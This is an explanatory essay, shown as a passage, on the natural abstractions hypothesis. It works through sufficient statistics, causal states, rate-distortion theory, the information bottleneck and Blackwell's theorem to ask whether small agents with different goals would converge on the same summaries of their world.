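# The Natural Abstractions Hypothesis: whether an agent smaller than its world can find one best model of it

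## What does the hypothesis claim?

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the conjecture that very large physical systems have small summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), developed it in a series of online essays. If Wentworth is right, a person and a neural network that both have to deal with trees will each form something close to the concept of a tree.

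In this literature, an abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out most of its detail and keeps what is needed for some set of predictions. "Summary" means the same thing here.

### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) uses two imaginary agents to explain why a mind needs to summarise its world. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of the environment she wants to understand. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it.

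The standard theory of rational learning suits Alexei. A Bayesian reasoner starts with many hypotheses, each a complete account of how the world might be, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as observations come in. Emmy can't start this way, because a complete account of her world would have to describe Emmy in every detail, and that alone would take up all the room she has. Demski and Garrabrant write that she is not capable of "storing a single valid hypothesis for the way the world works".

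Statisticians call the assumption she has lost *realizability*, meaning that the true state of affairs has at least some probability in the agent's starting beliefs. Even without realizability, if an agent gives hypothesis *h* a starting probability P(h) and updates by Bayes's rule, the probability it assigns to any run of observations is at least P(h) times the probability that *h* assigns. Its total predictive score can therefore never fall more than log₂(1/P(h)) bits behind that of *h*. For example, a hypothesis with a starting probability of 1 in 1,024 can beat the agent by at most 10 bits over a whole lifetime. Emmy can therefore predict nearly as well as the best model in her collection, even though every model in it is false.

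Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent's beliefs may still oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of latent variables (the hidden quantities a model uses to explain what the agent sees) may be poor. The last problem matters most for Wentworth's conjecture, because concepts like "tree" are latent variables. Good prediction doesn't guarantee that an agent has the right concepts, or that two good predictors have the same ones.

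Demski and Garrabrant allow that the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe might be short enough to write down. A small agent could then store a true theory of everything and still be unable to work out what follows from it. Even if Emmy memorised the right equations, she would not know whether the chair will hold her weight. She needs what they call a high-level model for that, one whose parts are things like tables and chairs.

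### What a summary keeps and what it loses

A gas is the standard example. One mole contains about 6 × 10²³ particles, and a classical description needs three numbers for each particle's position and three for its velocity, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers in all. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT (where *R* is a constant), gives the pressure *P* on the container from only three: the amount of gas *n*, the volume *V* and the temperature *T*. For one mole at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre box, the pressure is about 100 kilopascals, roughly that of the atmosphere, and it is the same for practically any arrangement of the particles.

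Those three numbers don't help you predict which molecule will next hit a particular spot on the wall. Wentworth makes this dependence on the question part of his account of abstraction in an earlier essay, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. An abstract model throws away information from a concrete model, but you can still use it to answer a certain class of questions reliably. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and water mains, but you can still use it to find the distance from Times Square to the Met. A builder deciding where to dig also needs a map of the water mains.

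Most abstractions are also inexact. Engineers model a computer chip as a set of logic gates, treating both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as a logical zero. This model is very good, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. Nearly every claim in this subject is implicitly approximate.

If the right summary of a system depends on the question, agents with different questions might keep quite different information, and they would seem unlikely to share concepts. Wentworth responds by arguing that nearly every agent mostly asks questions from one very broad class, those about things far away from the system.

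### Wentworth's three claims

He gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where he split it into three:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
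- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or many steps along a chain of causes. A gear in a gearbox is a simple example. It consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth's other example is an early scientist studying a sled on a slope. Billions of things might conceivably affect the sled's speed, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the hill, but Wentworth reckons that controlling perhaps a dozen variables is enough to get the same speed every time.

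He counts abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. One could run a detailed simulation of something realistic, measure what information reaches distant parts of it, and check whether that information is low-dimensional and whether it matches anything people recognise. He calls convergence a more mathematical claim. Ideally, theorems would specify which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, although in 2021 he wasn't sure what those theorems should look like and expected experiments with trained systems to guide him. Even with such theorems, someone would still have to find out whether brains and neural networks satisfy their assumptions.

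Convergence concerns what goes on inside agents, so agreement in their outward behaviour doesn't establish it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth pointed out that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt everything on the way out, and behave optimally, even though everything in between looked like noise. Two agents can therefore give identical answers without sharing any concepts.

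Nobody has specified which agents "a wide variety" covers. When Filan asked Wentworth which agents he had in mind, he replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question. He spoke loosely of agents "under selection pressure", which would include evolved animals and neural networks, whose training favours some internal settings over others. Until someone defines the class, a critic can't refute the hypothesis by finding two minds with different concepts, because a defender can always reply that one of them falls outside the class.

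The hypothesis is also mainly about physical things. In the same interview, Wentworth distinguishes abstractions like "water bottle", which depend on facts about our particular world, from mathematical ones like "information". He thinks a general theory of abstraction plus some mathematics would be enough for the mathematical ones.

### What "low-dimensional" means

People who write about the hypothesis use "low-dimensional" for at least three different properties, and a summary can have one without the others.

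Usually they mean few variables. Wentworth's example for Filan was his own water bottle, which contains about a mole of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation. Filan objected that the lid might be open, but that adds only a few more numbers, so the total stays in single or low double figures.

A "small" summary sometimes means one with few bits. Counting variables can then be misleading, because a single variable of unlimited precision can hold any amount of information. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.987 gives 0.192837, a single number that contains both. A summary with one variable is small only if there is a limit on how precisely it can be recorded.

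And sometimes they mean that the summary is easy to compute. For example, nobody knows a quick way to find whether a very large whole number has an odd or even number of prime factors, even though the answer is only one variable and one bit. An agent with limited computing power might never use such a summary, however short.

From here on, "low-dimensional" means few variables, each recorded to finite precision. Limits on bits or on computation go under their own names.

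### Some terms from information theory

Wentworth and his critics both work with a handful of standard concepts.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, because guessing heads is nearly always right.

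*Mutual information* measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed, on average, by knowing another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X, or the uncertainty about it, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For example, the roll of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, and learning whether the number is odd or even removes exactly 1 bit.

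Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them doesn't help you predict the other. For example, two thermometers in the same room tend to agree. But if you knew the room's true temperature, and the thermometers' errors were unrelated, reading one would not help you guess the reading on the other.

The true temperature in that example is a *latent variable*, or latent. Nobody observes it directly, but the model includes it because it explains why the thermometers agree.

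A *sufficient statistic* is a function f of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen target, so that P(target | data) = P(target | f(data)). If you flip a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. The full record takes 100 bits to write down, while the count takes fewer than 7. The full record is also sufficient, so the more useful concept is a *minimal* sufficient statistic, which can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads is minimal because you can compute it from the full record or any other sufficient statistic.

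Abstractability is the claim that some low-dimensional function of a system is approximately a sufficient statistic for everything far away. Wentworth often states this as conditional independence. For example, the motion of a resistor's molecules is independent of the motion of molecules in a distant part of the circuit, given the resistor's high-level behaviour. Ohm's law (V = IR) sums up that behaviour in a single number, the resistance.

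A system can share few bits with distant things and still have a large sufficient statistic. For example, each of a million independent switches might leak a millionth of a bit about its position to its own distant detector, for a total of one bit. An exact summary of what matters to the detectors would still have to record all million switches, because each detector depends slightly on its own switch. A summary that gave up a little accuracy could ignore all of them, and much of the later theory is about how to handle this tradeoff.

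### Nine narrower claims

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divided the hypothesis more finely in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), after checking their understanding with Wentworth in person. Their main complaint about earlier discussions was that people treated two ideas as one. The *universality hypothesis* is that many cognitive systems (brains, trained networks and anything else that learns and predicts) learn similar abstractions. The *redundant information hypothesis* is that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions correctly. Either could be true without the other: cognitive systems might learn similar abstractions that the mathematics fails to capture, or the mathematics might identify a well-defined set of summaries that few systems learn.

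Behind both lies a background claim, numbered 0. The table lists all nine, and its last column extends Wentworth's sorting into empirical and mathematical.

| Claim | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe permits good summaries vastly smaller than itself | Empirical |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn parts of one relatively small body of information | Mathematical for a defined class of learners, empirical for real ones |
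| 1b | The abstractions they use form a roughly discrete set | As 1a |
| 1c | General-purpose systems can learn all the abstractions in that set | As 1a |
| 1d | People and machine-learning models are among these systems | Empirical |
| 2a | Every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, meaning information present in many places at once | Match between an informal idea and a formal one |
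| 2b | A precise definition can capture that redundant information | Mathematical |
| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant | Empirical |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons why it is not | Empirical, with theorems about idealised systems |

Wentworth's convergence claim combines 1a, 1b and 1c, and his human-compatibility claim is the half of 1d that concerns people. His abstractability claim includes claim 0 and also links good summaries to information that matters far away. Chan, Lang and Jenner cover that link under 2d.

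Some version of claim 0 is uncontroversial, since engineers design computers without tracking electrons. Claim 1a is bolder. Different minds may attend to a gear's speed, mass or temperature, but the claim is that there is a great deal that practically none of them track, such as the exact thermal motion of one atom inside the gear. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth's working guess for the class of minds involved is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which is narrower than "most minds" but still leaves much open to dispute.

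If claim 1b is true, the abstractions are crisp. Let ω be the gear's speed of rotation and *T* its temperature. A mind could track each of them separately, or it could track only the combined quantity ω^α · T^β for some numbers α and β. Varying α and β smoothly gives an endless family of summaries, each of which keeps slightly different information from its neighbours. Under claim 1b, real minds use ω and *T* and almost never use the combinations. Chan, Lang and Jenner expect some variation, because agents with different values and surroundings will find slightly different summaries best, but the variation has to be small enough that concepts stay distinct.

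Claim 1c is about what minds could learn, rather than what they do learn. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept from a few examples when the first snow falls. If all general-purpose systems are like this, each can eventually learn the concepts of any other, though a larger mind may track things in more detail than a smaller one can. Claim 1d is that people use natural abstractions. It doesn't imply that they use all of them, and there may be many that no one has yet had reason to use.

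The second group of claims uses the idea of redundancy, which the gear again illustrates. You can calculate its rotation speed from any small patch by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle. But you can't recover the velocity of one particular atom from a patch on the far side. Claim 2a would be empty if everything were redundant in this way, so 2c has to accompany it. Claim 2b has two candidate definitions, and Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident of it than of most of the others.

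Claim 2a does not support claim 1b. Speed and temperature are both redundant, so ω^α · T^β is redundant for every α and β. Chan, Lang and Jenner state that all natural abstractions are supposed to be functions of redundant information, but that many functions of redundant information are not natural abstractions. If the set of natural abstractions is discrete, something other than redundancy must make it so.

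### Useful or unique

In a reply to Wentworth's 2021 essay, John Maxwell distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". The useful abstraction hypothesis is the weaker claim that some small summaries of the world predict well, and that different agents will often find and share them. The unique abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that there is a single natural set of such summaries, from which different agents draw their concepts. In science, the stronger claim would mean that each phenomenon has one natural theory, while the weaker claim allows several good ones.

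Claims 0 and 1a are enough for the weak reading. The strong reading also needs 1b, and it needs 1c if every general-purpose agent is to have access to the whole set of abstractions. Even then, agents don't have to use every abstraction in the set, so a desert tribe with no word for snow is not a counterexample. A tribe with a concept that overlapped with snow, was just as useful, and could not be translated into our concepts would be a real problem for the hypothesis. Natural abstractions can include man-made things. Chan, Lang and Jenner think cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees.

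A best model can be unique in the weak sense that agents keep the same information, or in the strong sense that they also divide it into the same concepts. Suppose one agent tracks a gear's ω and T, and another tracks the product ωT and the ratio ω/T. Multiplying the second agent's two numbers gives ω², and dividing the product by the ratio gives T². Since ω and T are both positive, each agent can work out everything the other knows, so they have the same information about the gear but divide it into different concepts. A minimal sufficient statistic is unique only in the weak sense: any two of them determine each other, and nothing in the definition favours one division over another. Human-compatibility requires the strong sense, because a word like "temperature" names one of the concepts.

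## What is the best model that an agent smaller than its world can hold?

The best model depends on what the agent wants to predict and how much it can store. If it has room for everything that helps its predictions, there is exactly one best summary, apart from the choice of labels. If it has less room, it has to accept some errors, and the best summary depends on which errors matter most.

### When nothing useful has to go

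Every summary groups together the possible data sets that give the same result. For example, counting the heads in three coin flips sorts the eight possible sequences into four groups, one of which contains HHT, HTH and THH.

A sufficient summary groups data together only if they lead to the same forecast, and a minimal one groups together all the data that do. These two conditions determine the groups completely. One person might label a group "two heads" and another "one tail", but they will sort the eight records in the same way. Any other sufficient summary, such as the full record, can only divide these groups further, so you can always compute the minimal summary from it.

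A unique summary can still be very large. For data from a bell curve, the number of observations, their sum, and the sum of their squares are a sufficient summary, however much data there is. But Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, cites a classical theorem showing that, roughly speaking, only the exponential families of distributions have sufficient statistics of a fixed size. For most other distributions, the summary has to grow with the data.

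### Causal states

An agent that lives in time has to predict the future from the past. James Crutchfield and Karl Young applied the same grouping idea to this problem in 1989, in work that grew into a field called computational mechanics. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

"Causal" has only a weak sense here, which is that one kind of event regularly follows another.

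A decade later, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the best summary of the past for an agent that wants to lose no predictive power. The causal state predicts as well as the full past because all the pasts in a state give the same forecast. The harder part of the proof shows that no other summary can predict as well with less memory. They measure memory by the entropy of the states, H(S), which they call the *statistical complexity* of the process.

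If a rival summary groups two pasts that give different forecasts, the agent can only forecast a blend of the two from that group. For example, suppose one past makes rain certain, the other rules it out, and both are equally common. The blend is a 50% chance of rain, which leaves the agent with 1 bit of uncertainty, whereas the full past would leave none. Grouping pasts with different forecasts always adds uncertainty, because a blend of different forecasts has more entropy than the forecasts have on average. So if a rival summary predicts as well as the full past, each of its groups must lie inside a single causal state. You can then work out the causal state from the rival's group. Since a variable never has less entropy than something you can compute from it, the rival summary has at least as much entropy as the causal state.

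The same argument shows uniqueness. If the rival summary has the same entropy as the causal states, it has no extra detail, so you can also work out its group from the causal state. The two summaries are then the same apart from their labels, except possibly on pasts that have zero probability.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that the current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state. If two pasts give the same forecast for every future, they still do when the same new observation is added to both. An agent with little memory can therefore update its state after each observation without storing past observations.

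The theorems depend on the agent having to predict the whole future. Consider a process that repeats 001 forever. An agent that predicts only the next symbol needs to distinguish two cases ("a 0 comes next" and "a 1 comes next"), which takes 0.918 bits. Predicting the whole future requires knowing which of the three positions the process is in, which takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that a coarser summary can be just as good for a limited stretch of the future. But an agent that kept only the two-case summary would soon be unable to predict even the next symbol, because after seeing a 0 it would not know whether that was the first 0 or the second.

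They also assume that the agent knows the exact probabilities, that these don't change over time, and that observations come in a single stream of separate steps. Some physical systems fit this description well enough. For example, *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to one-dimensional rows of magnetic spins.

### Two small worlds

The *golden mean process* is simple enough to work out entirely by hand. In the version that *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* analyses, each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that the symbol after a 0 is always 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. There are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 allowed strings of lengths 1 to 5, and the ratio between successive counts approaches the golden ratio as the length increases.

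This process has two causal states, because the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last one. In state A the last symbol was a 1, so the next is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. In state B the last symbol was a 0, so the next is always a 1.

The process enters B only when it produces a 0 from A, which it does half the time. It therefore spends half as much time in B as in A, or 1/3 of its time in B and 2/3 in A. The memory an agent needs is

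H(S) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Each step from A produces 1 bit of new randomness and each step from B produces none, so the average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per step. No agent can predict better than this, however much it remembers. An agent with no memory would face 0.918 bits of uncertainty per step, because it would know only that two-thirds of the symbols are 1s. An agent that remembered the last ten symbols would use 0.918 + 9 × 0.667 ≈ 6.92 bits of memory and predict no better than an agent that remembered only the last one.

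The past and future of this process share only about 0.252 bits, much less than the 0.918 bits that the agent has to store. The difference arises because the symbols that follow only partly reveal the state. If the next symbol is a 0, the process must have been in A, but if it is a 1, the process could have been in either state. The agent still always has to keep track of the state. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) calls the difference, exactly 2/3 of a bit, the *crypticity* of the process.

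The *Even process* needs the same amount of memory, but all of it is information that the past and future share. The process produces runs of 0s of any length, separated by runs of 1s whose length is always even. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict it, because they might all be 1s, and the agent would not know whether the current run was odd or even. The agent can instead keep a single two-way switch, flipping it at every 1 and resetting it at every 0. The switch's position is the best summary of the past, and the agent has to compute it because it isn't a piece of the data. When each free choice is a fair coin flip, the memory and the shared information are both 0.918 bits, and the new randomness is again 0.667 bits per step.

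The summary an agent needs of a process depends on what it is trying to infer. In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) compare predicting a process's future with inferring its past. In the golden mean process, the most recent symbol is enough to predict the future, but inferring the past takes only the next symbol.

They also describe a more serious problem for small agents. In many processes driven by hidden states, the past and future share a finite amount of information, but the causal states need infinite memory. Jurgens and Crutchfield consider this typical. A nearly random process can still contain faint correlations over very long stretches, and a perfect predictor has to store all of them, however little each one helps.

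Exact prediction is therefore a poor standard for an agent with limited memory. Suppose a world has two equally common causal states, one with a 50% chance of rain the next day and the other with a 50.1% chance. An exact predictor needs one bit of memory to tell them apart. Merging them would lose less than a millionth of a bit of predictive information per forecast.

### When the agent has to accept errors

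Claude Shannon worked out the limits of imperfect summaries in 1959. His central tool is the *rate-distortion function*, which Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, apply to people and machines with limited capacity:

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all Z for which the average of d(X,Z) is at most D.

X is the true state of the world, and Z is the agent's reconstruction of it from memory. The distortion d(x,z) measures how bad it is to believe z when the truth is x. D is the highest average distortion the agent will accept, and I(X;Z) is the number of bits about X that its memory must hold. You can also read the function in the other direction, as D(R), the lowest average distortion an agent with R bits can achieve. Each extra bit lowers this minimum by no more than the previous bit did.

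Fair coin flips are the easiest example. Let the distortion be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so that D is the error rate. A flip has 1 bit of entropy, so I(X;Z) = 1 − H(X|Z). Once the agent has its guess Z, the only thing left to learn is whether the guess is wrong. If that happens a fraction D of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most

H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

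The agent therefore needs at least 1 − H(D) bits per flip. It can get as close to this limit as it likes by encoding long sequences of flips together. With half a bit of memory per flip, its error rate can't go below the value of D for which H(D) = 0.5, which is about 11%. An agent that stored every second flip and guessed the rest would use the same amount of memory but be wrong 25% of the time.

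An example with one bit for every three flips shows where the improvement comes from. If you store the first flip and guess the other two, you make one error per three flips on average, or 33%. If you instead store the majority result and guess that all three flips matched it, you make one error when one flip differs from the other two, as in six of the eight possible sequences, and none when all three agree. That averages 0.75 errors per three flips, or 25%. Encoding much longer runs at the same rate would lower the error rate to about 17%.

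These numbers apply when all errors are equally bad. If only the odd-numbered flips mattered, half a bit per flip would be enough to avoid every error that matters, because the agent could store just those flips. Something therefore has to determine the distortion measure, and an agent's goals are one obvious source.

### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to derive the distortion from a prediction target. Their *information bottleneck* method chooses the summary T that gives

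min I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

X is what the agent observes, T is what it stores, and Y is what it wants to predict. The agent computes T from X alone, perhaps with some randomness, so T can't contain any information about Y that X doesn't. I(X;T) is the number of bits the agent stores about its observations, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits T provides about Y. β is how many bits of memory the agent would use to gain one bit of prediction.

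This amounts to rate-distortion theory with a particular distortion measure, the difference between the forecast from X and the forecast from T. Millidge proposes something similar for any set of questions, where an abstraction "leaks" to the extent that its answers, worked out with as few further assumptions as possible, differ from the true ones.

T never contains more information about Y than about X, so if β is 1 or less, the agent can do no better than to store nothing. As β increases, storing more becomes worthwhile. In the limit of large β, the best T keeps everything in X that helps predict Y and nothing else, which makes it a minimal sufficient statistic. If X is the past and Y is the future, the values of this T are the causal states again.

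Storing the state of the golden mean process takes 0.918 bits of memory and provides 0.252 bits about the future, so it beats storing nothing only if β is more than about 3.65. Storing the state of the Even process takes the same amount of memory but provides 0.918 bits about the future, so it beats storing nothing for any β above 1.

### A world of a thousand copies

Now suppose a world has 1,000 cells, each a noisy copy of the same hidden bit. The hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and noise flips each copy independently 10% of the time. The noise contributes H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits of entropy per cell, or about 469 bits in total, and the hidden bit adds 1 more, so the cells hold about 470 bits.

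An agent sees all 1,000 cells and wants to predict a new one, which is another noisy copy of the hidden bit. Without any information, it would have 1 bit of uncertainty. If it knew the hidden bit, the noise would still leave 0.469 bits, so it can learn at most 0.531 bits about the new cell. It can get practically all of this by storing one bit, the majority value of the cells. The majority can be wrong only if the noise has flipped at least half of them, and the probability of that is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. The other 469 bits of information in the cells record which ones the noise flipped, which doesn't help predict a new cell.

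But the agent has to store the right bit. Storing the value of a single cell also takes one bit, but that cell matches the unseen one only 82% of the time and provides 0.32 bits of information about it. Storing the majority value of three cells provides 0.46 bits.

Under the exact theory, the majority value isn't strictly sufficient. If k of the 1,000 cells are 1s, the odds that the hidden bit is 1 are 9^(2k − 1000) to 1. Every count gives different odds, so the minimal sufficient statistic has to distinguish all 1,001 possible counts. That takes about 6.3 bits of memory, and the 5.3 bits beyond the majority value improve the prediction by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ bits, so the majority value would be good enough for any agent with limited memory.

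The table shows the lowest error rate the agent can achieve when it has to reproduce the cells it has already seen, rather than predict a new one. It compares this world with 1,000 independent fair coin flips. The figures are rounded and ignore small corrections for the finite number of cells.

| Memory | Error rate, 1,000 noisy copies | Error rate, 1,000 independent flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
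| 1 bit | 10% | 49% |
| 184 bits | 5% | 25% |
| 470 bits | 0% | 12% |
| 1,000 bits | 0% | 0% |

In the world of copies, the first bit reduces the error rate by 40 percentage points, and the next 183 bits reduce it by only 5 more. An agent that uses its memory well will therefore know the majority value, whether it can store 1 bit or 470. Two agents that saw different halves of the cells would also store the same bit. In the world of independent flips, there is no bit that every agent would want to store.

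Wentworth's abstractability claim implies that physical systems are more like the world of copies. Rate-distortion theory can describe both kinds of world but gives no reason to expect either.

### The big world hypothesis

In all these examples, the agent studies a world that it isn't part of, and somebody has set its memory limit by hand. Apart from that limit, the agent is like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, who plays his video game from outside. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) is closer to the position of Emmy, who is part of her world. The hypothesis is that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one.

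Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive the memory limit from the agent's place inside its environment. They consider environments that can run any computer program and in which every part changes by the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such an environment is a program running on a patch of the grid. The patch can be any finite size, but the grid is always larger. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent whose inputs are the cells around its internal state faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard machine learning problem in which the environment moves from state to state and the agent sees only part of each one.

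They then give the agent a goal, *interactivity*, which they define using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent does well if its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. With this goal, an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can represent much less, sustained more of it as they grew.

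The world of copies shows the advantage of continued learning. Suppose the world draws a new hidden bit every morning. An agent that stored Monday's majority value and then stopped learning would predict Tuesday's unseen cells correctly 50% of the time. An agent that replaced the stored bit each day would be right 90% of the time with the same amount of memory.

However, some of the pressure to keep learning in Lewandowski and colleagues' setting comes from the goal they chose. Interactivity rewards an agent for moving on to behaviour it can still learn about, and they show that agents pursuing it create changing conditions for themselves by changing how they act. An agent whose only goal is to predict the golden mean process can learn the two-state model once and never revise it. Their result supports continual learning as the best policy for one kind of agent, but doesn't prove that every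 small agent in a large world needs it.

If small agents have to keep replacing their models, two of them may hold quite different summaries at any one time. The convergence claim would then have to be about which summaries agents would learn in the same circumstances. This is close to claim 1c in Chan, Lang and Jenner, that general-purpose systems can learn all the natural abstractions even if they don't use all of them.

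### How many best models are there?

An agent with enough room and a fixed target has a best model, but it is unique only in the weak sense. The theory determines what information the model holds but not how to divide that information into concepts, as with the gear's speed and temperature.

For an agent with less room, the best summary depends on how much room it has and on how distortion is measured. Even when both are fixed, several summaries can tie for best.

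Suppose an agent has to record two fair coin flips with one two-way switch. It could record the first flip and guess the second, which gets 25% of flips wrong on average. Recording the second and guessing the first is just as good. It could also record whether both flips were heads, then guess two heads if they were and two tails if they weren't. This gets one flip wrong in two of the four equally likely cases, so the error rate is again 25%. No other way of using the switch does better. Three agents could therefore use three equally good summaries, and none could always work out from its own record what the others had recorded.

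Long runs of flips have the same problem. At half a bit per flip, the lowest possible error rate is 11%, and many different codes come close to it. Two agents with different codes could have the same error rate while each remained unsure about much of what the other had stored.

Paying attention to something can also tie with ignoring it. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) argue that abstractions arise because agents have limited capacity. In their example, an agent faces one of two equally likely tasks. One action scores 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 in both. The agent maximises its average score minus 1/β times the mutual information between task and action, so 1/β sets the penalty for adapting to the task. When the penalty is low, the agent picks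 the action that scores 1 in each task, and when it is high, the agent ignores the task and always picks the compromise. Genewein and Braun found that the agent switches abruptly between the two at a penalty of about 0.55 per nat (about 1.44 bits) of information.

With that penalty on information, two quite different policies are equally good. One agent can use about 0.41 bits of information about the task to choose the right specialist action 86% of the time, for an average score of 0.86, or 0.7 after the penalty. Another agent can ignore the task and score 0.7 without incurring a penalty.

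Other criteria could break some of these ties. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, wants an abstraction to preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time an agent spends planning or learning. Two summaries that use the same amount of memory may differ greatly in these respects, so agents with the same hardware and training might settle on the same one, though agents with different hardware might not.

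In the world of copies, agents need no such tiebreaker, because the majority value is clearly the best one-bit summary. An agent that stored a single cell instead would gain by switching. If small agents converge in the real world, it will be because some summaries, like this one, are so much better than the alternatives that agents with different budgets and measures of error still choose them.

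## Would agents with different goals and senses choose the same summary?

Agents with different goals and senses generally would not choose the same summary. An agent with little memory keeps the information its goals require, so two agents with different goals can end up with summaries that have nothing in common. Their summaries match only when something about the world makes the same information useful to both.

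Agents with different goals can need different summaries of the same world. Suppose a world consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and an agent sees both but can remember only one bit and has to act from memory. If you reward it for guessing A correctly, it should store A, and likewise for B. If you reward it for guessing whether A and B match, it should store whether they match, which gives no information about A alone or B alone.

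| What the agent stores | Success guessing A | Success guessing B | Success guessing whether they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Whether A and B match | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Whether both are 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The online essay *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) studies this kind of choice in general. In its model, an encoder turns each state of the world into one of a limited number of signals, perhaps with some randomness. A policy then picks an action from the signal alone, and the agent's payoff depends on that action and the true state. An encoder's value to an agent is the highest average payoff that any policy can get from its signals. Two encoders count as the same if they differ only in how they label the signals.

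In this model, agents with different payoffs converge if they prefer the same encoder, but nothing guarantees that they will. Any way of sorting the states into groups is the best one for some goal, because you can always reward the agent for naming the right group.

### Blackwell's theorem

Some sources of information are better than others for every purpose. The statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly which ones in the early 1950s. Suppose one sensor reports A correctly 90% of the time, and a second sensor copies the first one's reading but flips it 10% of the time, so it is right 82% of the time. Nobody should prefer the second sensor, because anyone with the first can imitate it by randomly flipping 10% of the readings.

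The second sensor is a *garbling* of the first, which means that you can produce its signals from the first sensor's signals and some random noise, without looking at the world again. Write s for a signal from the first source, t for a signal from the second, and x for the state of the world. The second source is a garbling of the first if there are fixed probabilities g(t|s) such that, for every x,

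P(t|x) = Σ g(t|s) P(s|x), summed over s.

Blackwell's theorem is that, given two sources of information, every decision-maker does at least as well with the first as with the second if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

Imitation proves the "if" part. The proof of the "only if" part starts with all the policies an agent could follow using the first source. Each policy gives a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state. Choosing between two policies at random gives a blend of their tables, so the possible tables form a convex set (the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set). An agent that has the second source and simply announces its signal also has a table. If the second source isn't a garbling of the first, this table lies outside the set, and by a theorem of geometry some flat boundary separates the two. The boundary has one coefficient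 for each pair of state and action. An agent with those coefficients as payoffs does better with the second source than any policy could do with the first. In the two-bit world, if the first source reports A and the second reports B, then rewarding correct guesses of B is one such set of payoffs.

A source that provides more information isn't necessarily better for every agent. If the world had a third bit, C, a source reporting A and B would provide twice as much information as one reporting only C, but an agent betting on C would still prefer the source that reports C.

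For summaries without randomness, one is a garbling of another only if you can form its groups by merging the other's. You can't do this with two different summaries that have the same number of groups, so neither is better for everyone. Agents with equal memories and unrestricted goals will therefore never all agree on a summary, unless they can store everything.

### What makes agents agree

More memory is the simplest remedy. With two bits of memory, every agent in the two-bit world can store the full state, and none would gain by storing anything else. But this hardly helps an agent much smaller than its world.

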